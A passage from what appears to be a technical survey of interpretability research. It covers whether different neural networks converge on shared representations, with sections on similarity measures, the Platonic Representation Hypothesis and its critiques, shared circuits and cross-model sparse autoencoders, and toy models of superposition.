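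The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at inputs that are close together. For each input $i$, the researcher lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and averages the share that the lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The two measures can disagree sharply. Here are two invented networks that represent each word by a single number:

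| | cat | dog | car | bus | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so with $k=1$ the neighbour score is a perfect 1. CKA is only 0.26, because the group that lies in the middle differs between the networks.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

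Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, objectives and data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are similarly partial views of the same reality, and networks trained on either recover more and more of that reality.

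They first compared 78 vision models by how much their ten nearest neighbours overlapped for each of 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks agreed more with one another. However, 60 of the models had learned from dozens of different image collections, some of them synthetic. If these were mostly the weaker models, they may have disagreed because of their unusual training data rather than because they performed worse.

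The second comparison was between language models and vision models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and again compared the ten nearest neighbours. For each pair of models they tried every combination of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The best score was 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 at any one pair of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

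Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit a model trained on many tasks. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, whereas small networks fall short of it in different ways. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and if this tendency grows with size, it keeps large networks from using their spare capacity in ways that differ from one network to another. They support these ideas with earlier research and did not vary one cause while holding the others fixed.

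"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" bases its case for a shared endpoint on an idealised world in which each event has exactly one image and one description, and neither loses any information. In this world, when a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, the inner product of its activations for two observations comes to reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Those frequencies are the same for images and descriptions, so image networks and text networks end up with the same pattern of inner products.

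Real images and captions do lose information. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few captions describe everything in a picture. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the information two sources share limits how similar their representations can become. In line with this, longer and more detailed captions raised the scores.

### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated.

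Suppose two networks assign each of $n$ inputs a list of $d$ random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. In both tables, the diagonal cells hold the inner product of an activation with itself, which is about $d$. The other cells are positive or negative at random, with a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$. In the numerator of CKA, the $n$ diagonal cells contribute about $nd^2$, while the rest cancel out on average. The sum of squares for each table is about $nd^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2d$ from the rest. This gives

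$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 inputs, two meaningless representations score about 0.09 if they have 100 dimensions, 0.5 if they have 1,000, and 0.89 if they have 8,000. Subtracting the average activation first barely changes these figures. The activations of real networks vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to be higher for wider networks. The neighbour score's chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on the number of dimensions.

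Searching for the best pair of layers adds a second distortion by making deeper models look more similar too. Two models with 12 and 32 layers have 384 possible pairs, and the highest of 384 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with some other image's caption, recompute the score, and repeat this several hundred times. They then find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score $s$:

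$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 when the threshold is 0.5. If the researcher reports the best pair of layers, each shuffle has to repeat the search for that pair.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. These are the correlations between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models:

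| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that removes small-sample bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The growth of global similarity with capability mostly disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained for ordinary CKA. A version of CKA that emphasises nearby inputs showed no alignment, so the models seem to place the same inputs near each other but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Video models gave the same result, though only the larger ones showed a clear trend.

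The correction barely affects the original measurements, because Huh and colleagues had tried CKA, found only a very weak trend, and based their case on shared neighbours. But it weakens their conclusion, because sharing a few neighbours is a much weaker form of similarity than sharing a model of reality.

Even agreement about neighbours depends on how many inputs the researcher uses. A beagle's ten nearest neighbours may be the other dogs in a set of 1,024 images but all beagles in a set of a million, where models have to agree on finer details to pick the same ten. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that agreement scores fall sharply on larger collections unless $k$ grows in proportion, and that the tendency for stronger language models to score higher levels off among recent models. They conclude that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

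### A lattice of criteria

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies reach different conclusions because they require different kinds of agreement. They order the criteria by strength:

| What two networks must agree on | Where it comes in |
|---|---|
| All distances between inputs | What the Platonic hypothesis claims |
| All distances, apart from one overall scale | A CKA of 1 |
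| The order of all distances, from the closest pair to the farthest | |
| For each input, the ranking of all other inputs by distance | |
| For each input, its $k$ nearest neighbours | The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis; the Aristotelian hypothesis |

If two networks agree exactly on one row, they also agree on every row below it, but not necessarily on the rows above. Some pairs of criteria don't fit this order because neither implies the other, and Shi and colleagues call the whole structure a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top, but the evidence for it comes from weaker criteria near the bottom.

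*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations between inputs from the distances between them. It argues that the relations converge globally, using minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. But a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared, so the trees add little to the neighbour score with $k=1$.

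Shi and colleagues also object to the calibration of CKA. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and when researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level. Those may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small and a large language model give these scores with the same vision model:

| | Best raw CKA | Highest chance level in any pair of layers | Calibrated score |
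|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The calibrated score falls with size. But if the chance level is only 0.10 for both models at the layers that match best, the calibrated scores there would be 0.44 and 0.56, which rise with size. Shi and colleagues report such a reversal in the first LLaMA models, where calibration changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

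This explanation fits ordinary CKA better than the bias-corrected version. Shi and colleagues prove that the corrected version has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should hardly affect its trend unless the scores are nearly equal. Yet Gröger and colleagues found that calibration reduced the trend from 0.65 to −0.01.

The lattice also yields predictions about separately trained networks. Shi and colleagues analyse two simple learners trained to distinguish related pairs of inputs from random pairs, each with a different loss function. As the training data grow, a squared distance of $D$ in the first learner comes to correspond to $2(1-e^{-D/(2t)})$ in the second, where $t$ is a setting of the first learner's loss. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The order of the distances stays the same, so each input has the same nearest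 neighbours in both learners, but their CKA stays below 1 no matter how much data they are trained on.

This result is much more precise than "networks converge" and has explicit conditions. It also gives a reason why different objectives might produce the pattern Gröger and colleagues observed. Shi and colleagues confirmed their main predictions in the simple models they had analysed, but several predictions failed in trained networks that do not meet the assumptions.

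### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange texts similarly enough, it should be possible to line up their representations without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for text-embedding models, the kind that Peng and colleagues studied with SAEs. The system, vec2vec, learns to map both models' embeddings into a common space without receiving matched pairs of embeddings of the same text.

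In one test, embeddings were translated into the space of a model called GTR, and each was matched to the closest of 8,192 texts. The match was correct 99% of the time. The translations were still far from exact, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the true embeddings, an angle of about 37°. A standard method for matching two clouds of points reached a similarity of 0.70 but almost never picked the right text. A high cosine similarity alone is therefore poor evidence that a translation has preserved what distinguishes one text from another.

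Agreement within small groups is not enough for this kind of translation. In the example with six words, both networks pair "cat" with "dog" and "car" with "bus", but someone who saw only the unlabelled points could not tell which pair was which. The groups must also be arranged similarly in both networks, and irregularly enough to tell them apart. Neighbour lists could provide this arrangement if they overlapped enough to connect all the texts, as a person can assemble a map from overlapping pieces. The 16% overlap between the best-matched vision and language models is probably far too little.

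Vec2vec can bend and stretch each space, so translation can succeed even when the distances differ. On the lattice, successful translation requires much more agreement than a few shared neighbours, but less than the top row. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) is a stricter test because it allows only linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a space but not bend it. All the models in these experiments represent text, so the results don't show that a text model and a vision model are this similar.

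### Shared training data

Text-embedding models probably learn from many of the same web pages, which could account for much of their agreement. Shared training examples cannot fully explain the agreement between vision and language models, because DINOv2, one of the vision models compared, learned only from images, and the language models learned only from text.

Image and text data could still share a human source. People photograph dogs on leads and also write about dogs on leads, and photographers and writers both leave out most of what happens in the world. Two networks might agree because they have learned the same human habits of selection. This would not contradict the Platonic hypothesis outright, since the hypothesis already attributes convergence to the data, but it would limit any law to networks trained on what people put online. The law would not cover a network trained on,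 for example, measurements from a factory.

Some evidence suggests that the similarity comes from the training data. CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did, and further training on image classification reduced that agreement. As evidence against this explanation, Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who found compatible representations in two vision models trained on different collections, one mostly of objects and the other of places, though both collections consist of photographs taken by people.

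The large comparisons use existing models, which differ in size, data and training all at once, so they cannot separate the effects of these factors on similarity. To do that, researchers would have to train networks of the same design on datasets whose overlap they control.

### What a representation is about

Even if two networks arranged all inputs identically, it might be unclear what they represented. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to machine learning a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a person's brain enters the same state when they see a dog and when they mistake a horse for a dog in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and the person has made no mistake. A theory of representation has to explain why the state represents only dogs and the person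 is wrong about the horse.

Measures of similarity can show that two networks organise their inputs alike, but not what their representations stand for. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow, two networks may both place wolves close together because of the snow. Their representations would match perfectly, but nobody could tell from the match whether they represented wolves or snow. Landau and Keren conclude that convergence does not show that networks are recovering the structure of reality. The networks may only have found similar, effective ways of organising large amounts of data.

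*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the supposed endpoint of convergence, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This objection works against the looser statements of the hypothesis but has less force against the mathematical version, in which networks converge on a particular table of inner products that depends on that distribution.

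Landau and Keren draw on theories that tie the content of a state to its function, including how later parts of the system use it. Testing that function requires interventions, which neither CKA nor the neighbour score involves. Model stitching comes closer to such a test. Lenc and Vedaldi ran an image through the first layers of one vision model, applied a simple learned map, and passed the result to the remaining layers of another. The combined model still worked well, so the second model's later layers could use what the first had computed. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. The learned map may explain part of this success, but Huh and colleagues also describe work by Moschella and others that did without one, combining the encoder of a model trained on English with the decoder of a model trained on French. This method represented each input by its similarities to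 other inputs, so the decoder relied on the same kind of relations that CKA and the neighbour score compare.

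## Features and circuits shared between models

Universality is the claim that different networks share the same parts, such as features and circuits. Two networks can arrange the same inputs in similar ways without sharing these parts. Chris Olah and others proposed universality in *Zoom In* (2020) after finding detectors for curves and other simple features in several image classifiers with different designs. They thought that if the strongest form of the claim was true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in every new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

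Yixuan Li and others had already tested a version of the idea in *Convergent Learning* (2015) by pairing neurons between image classifiers that started from different random weights. Only some neurons had counterparts in the other networks. Groups of neurons often spanned the same subspace in two networks but divided it along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues later found a similar pattern in unstable SAE latents.

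### When two circuits count as the same

A researcher who finds a circuit usually records where it is, for example in head 1 of layer 3. That record is useless for another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two training runs can produce the same head and put it in different places. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five axes along which circuits in two models might correspond:

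| Axis | What the models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both have a head that attends to the previous token |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | Both form it after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it is, in absolute or relative terms | Both have it about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | In both, a head in a later layer uses its output |
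| Configurational | Which region of weight or activation space it occupies | Its weights lie in the same region in both |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary, since different circuits can do the same job in different ways, just as different species can. The other axes make a universality claim more precise. A claim that two models both have a certain kind of attention head is hard to contradict when each model has hundreds of heads to search, but a claim about when that head forms in training or how deep in the network it is can easily turn out wrong.

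### Previous-token heads in 36 networks

Trott tested two of the axes on a very simple component, the previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The test used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, in nine seeds each, all trained on the same data. Each network read ten English stories at 16 stages of its training. Every head $h$ then received a score for each sentence:

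$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to the previous token. In a four-token sentence, a head scores 0.8 if it directs 90%, 70% and 80% of its attention from the second, third and fourth tokens to the token before each.

In all four sizes, the score of the best head began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve with training step as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation in best scores across all 36 networks ($R^2$ = 0.95). In larger models, the score started to climb slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The curves of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models of different sizes had an average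 of 0.95. Any two curves that stay flat and then climb will correlate strongly, so the shared starting point is better evidence than these correlations.

The heads' layer positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was only some tendency for heads to appear in the middle layers.

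Someone training a tenth seed could therefore predict when a previous-token head will form to within a factor of about four (between 512 and 2,000 steps), but not exactly where. This generalisation is limited to Pythia models, and because they share a training recipe, the experiment can't show what determines when the heads form. Other studies that Trott cites found that several specialised circuits begin to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens into training, so the timing may be roughly similar in other models. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and notes that this does not establish what they contribute to the model's predictions.

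### Induction heads

Induction heads, which let a model continue "ABABA" with "B", are the strongest case of a recurring circuit. They depend on previous-token heads. Suppose a text mentions "Lake Orrin" and later contains the word "Lake" again. At "Orrin", a previous-token head attends to "Lake" and adds to the activation for "Orrin" the information that the token before it was "Lake". At the second "Lake", an induction head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "Orrin" and raises its probability as the next token. Because the induction head needs the earlier head's output, the circuit takes at least two layers. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on repeated strings of random tokens, which gives researchers an easy way to search for it.

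Catherine Olsson and others reported induction heads in transformers ranging from two-layer networks to models with billions of parameters in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). According to Trott, induction heads in different models correspond on four of the five axes: they do the same thing, develop along similar trajectories, occupy similar relative positions and work with a previous-token head. The last similarity adds no evidence, because working with a previous-token head is part of the definition of an induction head.

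Trott also suggests that induction circuits recur because they operate on sequences of tokens, which are what the model processes, and because text repeats itself, so copying an earlier continuation directly improves predictions. This explanation suggests a conditional law that an induction circuit should form in any transformer with enough layers whose training data contain useful repetition. It also suggests that circuits for concepts further removed from next-token prediction may recur less reliably.

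Researchers disagree about what induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its weights. Olsson and others proposed that the heads might account for most of it. The heads appeared in the same short stretch of training when models suddenly got better at using earlier text, and an architectural change that made the heads easier to form also changed when this improvement occurred. But they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and copying repeated names and phrases would improve that score by itself.

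In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested models on prompts with a few solved examples of a task. They found that performance, especially in larger models, depended mainly on heads other than induction heads. The output of these heads encodes the task (such as "give the opposite"), and many of them had started as induction heads and changed during training. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the induction circuit exists in many models than that it is important in any of them.

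### Matching neurons and moving directions

Most features lack a definition as clear as that of an induction head, so researchers have to match them by their activity. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and others compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that were consistently active on the same inputs. This is low for such similar models, but it counts only features that line up with single neurons. Two networks could share a feature that lies along a different mixture of neurons in each.

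Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, allowed for such mixtures by learning a map between the two activation spaces. It has the form $h_B \approx h_A P + b$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations for the same token. A second map runs in the other direction, and training rewards the pair for undoing each other. The researchers tested the maps by joining one model's early layers to the other's later ones, as Lenc and Vedaldi had done with vision models. These are the losses for next-token prediction, where lower is better:

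| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues take the results as support for a weak form of universality. The hybrids work, but all six predict text worse than the smaller model alone, though one does so by only 0.01. So the maps carry over much but not all of what the second model needs.

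The same maps can transfer an SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. One map takes the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, where the SAE reconstructs it, and another takes the reconstruction back. Between the two Gemma models, the transferred SAEs left 21–42% of the variance unexplained, partly because their directions span a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model's activation space. In the Pythia pair, however, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached high explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch.

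Individual directions transferred between models with mixed success. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on the larger model's activations as probes trained on those activations directly. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language. The transferred vector worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages but barely worked for others, so an average would describe few of the languages. Claims of universality may have to be limited to particular kinds of feature. The three model pairs are also easy cases, since the models in each pair come from one family and learned from the same data.

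### One dictionary for several models

Two projects from 2026 connect models from different makers. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) built a common space for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. Each model has its own linear maps into and out of the space, and all four models share two small networks between those maps. They trained the system to reconstruct each model's activations after mapping them into the space and back, to predict the other models' activations for the same text, and to place the models' points for the same text close together.

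They then trained one SAE on the common space, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. When two models read the same text, their sets of active latents had an overlap (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.59 to 0.61. An overlap of 0.6 means that the models shared 24 of their 32 active latents. Random sets would score about 0.001. They also attached a fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, by training only its two maps. OLMo 2's overlap with the other four models was 0.60 to 0.61, even though the SAE had been trained without it.

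*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains a single SAE on four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with one to two billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so latent 500, for example, has a different direction in each. The models share only the numbering of the latents, and latent 500 is meant to be active on the same texts in all four. In about half of the training steps, a vote across the models determines which 128 latents are used, and in the rest, one model's selection is used for all four. The loss also requires each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

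When 128 latents were later selected separately for each model on held-out text, an average of about 59 were the same in all four. For a typical latent, 37 of the 50 tokens that activated it most strongly were the same in any two models, compared with 15 for separately trained SAEs whose latents the researchers paired afterwards. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate ones.

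### What joint training imposes

These overlaps are much higher than those between SAEs that differ only in seed, although the models differ far more. This is because joint training optimises for agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it directly optimises which latents activate and how strongly, two of their three criteria for a shared dictionary. The loss did not include the third criterion, whether a latent means the same thing in each model.

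In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested how much the loss contributes by removing the requirement that models reconstruct one another. Each model's own reconstruction barely changed, from 94.5% to 94.3% of what a separate SAE achieved. But the variance that one model's code explained in another fell from 60% to 4%, and the overlap in strongest tokens fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. The aligned and unaligned dictionaries describe each model about equally well, so the separate models' activations give no reason to prefer the aligned one, or in Joshi and colleagues' terms, reconstruction does not identify which latents are shared.

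The loss cannot, however, add information to the activations, because the language models' weights stay fixed. If separate encoders for Llama and Qwen activate nearly the same latents on text that neither encoder was trained on, both models must carry much the same information in an easily readable form. This is a finding about the models, but it doesn't show that either model uses those latents as its own units of computation. A joint dictionary could give both models a "red square" latent even if each represents colour and shape separately.

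Some of the information the models share may also come directly from the text, as it probably did in the random networks that Heap and colleagues studied. Training a shared dictionary on randomised copies of the four models would show how much of the overlap requires learning.

The models attached later are a better test because they were not used to form the dictionary. OLMo's overlap of 0.60 to 0.61 is still weaker evidence than it seems, because Kim and colleagues trained OLMo's encoder to match the average of the other four models' points, and an SAE that receives nearly the same point will activate nearly the same latents. It is more informative that a linear map could do this for new documents with the shared networks fixed, and that 10,000 training positions worked about as well as 100,000.

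Ognev and colleagues similarly attached Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another company, to their finished dictionary, which explained slightly more variance than Hunyuan's own SAE did. They also attached Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three of every four blocks, and the dictionary explained 97% as much variance as Qwen's own SAE. A dictionary learned from standard transformers can therefore describe at least one model with a partly different design.

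### Which models fit, and what they do with shared features

The overlap of about 0.6 applies to models already known to line up with Llama, which limits how "universal" the shared features are. Before training, Kim and colleagues screened nine candidates by fitting a linear map between each one's activations and Llama's and checking how often the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096. They kept the four candidates that scored at least 98.6% and excluded the other five, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which all scored below 5%. The screen gives a clear answer for any one model, but only after someone has run it on that model, so it doesn't provide a way to predict from a model's design or data whether it will fit.

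Failing the screen is weak evidence that a model has different features. Ognev and colleagues successfully included a smaller Gemma 3 model, though they read it at about 85% of its depth, while Kim and colleagues read theirs at the halfway point. A more flexible map might also have succeeded where the linear map failed.

All these models learned to predict text, largely from the web, and almost all are standard transformers, so the effects of design and data are again hard to separate. Trott mentions work that comes closer to separating them, in which Zhang and others found analogous circuits in models trained on different languages.

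Models can also share a feature and use it differently. To test this, Kim and colleagues took the activation for the last token of a text from the middle of one model, translated it, and inserted it into another model. In 72–88% of cases, the second model predicted the same next token as it would have on its own. The two original models agreed in only 59–67% of cases. So the second model can use the translated activation, and it mostly determines how that activation is used. But the second model kept its own activations for all the earlier tokens and could have drawn on those as well.

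The evidence that a shared set of latents can label concepts in several models is much stronger than the evidence that those latents affect each model's behaviour in the same way. The shared SAE reconstructs activations less faithfully than its overlaps might suggest. When Kim and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for separate SAEs. Each model may depend partly on details that the shared SAE leaves out. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly individual latents affected each model's output, and found an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Steering with the same latent often pushed all four models towards the same concept, but latents that detect single tokens never worked for steering.

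### A workspace in Claude and Qwen

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a general principle about what some representations are for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that models reason with a small set of representations that they can also put into words, while most of their processing happens outside this set. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a few items at a time available to many specialised processes.

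To find this set, the researchers measured how small changes to an activation affect what the model says later. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the final-layer activation for the same or a later token. Combining $J_\ell$ with the output weights gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "Spanish" at some point. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens and call the set of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space.

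Any language model has such directions by construction, and they will affect what it says. Surprisingly, they also carry unspoken steps in its reasoning. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude reads a passage in Spanish and the experimenters swap "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked about the passage, the model says that the language is French, the word for hello is "Bonjour" and the old currency is the franc. But when it continues the text, it still writes in Spanish. If the direction only made the model more likely to say "French", that would not explain why it also names the franc.

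The titles of the paper and of Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), refer to language models in general, but the original examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neel Nanda, who worked on the OthelloGPT probes and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reports in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another family. He suspects, however, that some of the finer details may not generalise between models. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article, applies the lens to a small example on an open model, which shows that the tool can be used on other models but does not test the whole theory.

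Nanda's results include a possible difference between Claude and Qwen in how they answer two-step questions. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital, without representing France as a separate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate answer in the middle layers worked much better than swapping the final one, which favours the two-step account. In Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts Nanda examined, so the results on those prompts do not rule out the alternative.

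Replication in a second family shows that the workspace is not unique to Claude, but both families consist of large transformers trained on text. The lens is also limited in its basic form to concepts that correspond to a single token. Nanda offers a reason to expect something similar in other models. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, a consistent direction means they don't each need their own format, much as programmers agree on a standard interface. A concept that only one circuit produces and one other uses may have no such direction. This would limit the principle, and researchers could test it by checking whether the concepts with the most circuits that use them also have the directions that work across the widest range of prompts.

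## Experiments on small networks trained for the purpose

Comparisons between existing language models cannot separate the effects of size, data and design, and nobody knows which features the models have. Researchers can avoid both problems by training very small networks on artificial data. They choose the features, so they know the right answer in advance, and they can change one possible cause, such as how often a feature occurs, while keeping everything else the same. However, the results may not apply to any network that people use.

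### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of $n$ numbers into a shorter list of $m$ numbers and then restore the original. Each number in the list $x$ is the strength of one feature. The network computes

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the inner product of the activation with every direction, which gives one reading per feature. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU sets negative results to zero.

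The experimenters control each feature's sparsity and importance. Sparsity is the probability that the feature is absent from an input. When the feature is present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. Importance, $I_i$, is the weight on the feature's squared error in the loss, $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$.

Without the ReLU, the network gives the $m$ most important features a perpendicular direction each and ignores the others, however sparse they are. For such a linear network, the loss behaves like

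$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Once every dimension is in use, the rise from adding another feature always cancels the fall. The ReLU changes this balance because, when two features point in opposite directions, an input that contains only one of them produces a negative reading for the other, which the ReLU sets to zero without adding any error.

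The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$. Let $p$ be the share of inputs in which each feature is present. Dropping a feature costs its variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$, because the best the network can do is always output the average. Opposite directions cause errors only when both features are present, and these cost $p^2/3$ on average:

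| Share of inputs with each feature | Loss from dropping one | Loss from opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Both losses change smoothly, but they cross at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.57, where the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the jump comes at $p = 0.16$. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing, and found it both in formulas of this kind and in trained networks.

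The formulas compare only the arrangements that someone thought to include. Tom McGrath's exact calculation for a version without biases revealed a further regime, in which both features point the same way (cited in Shi, Li and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present in 5% of inputs, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. The inner product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and −0.81 to the readings of the other two. The ReLU removes the −0.81, and a bias of −0.31 removes the 0.31:

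| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 present: reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 present: reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, and trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. They do not compensate for the error in the last row, where features 1 and 3 occur together but the output contains only feature 2, which is absent from the input. But if each feature occurs in 5% of inputs, a given pair occurs together in only 0.25% of them, so such errors add little to the loss.

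Elhage and colleagues then made one feature rarer. At first the pentagon stretched as the other directions moved into the space. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best network dropped it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Their diagrams are therefore a better guide to which arrangement minimizes the loss than to what a single training run produces.

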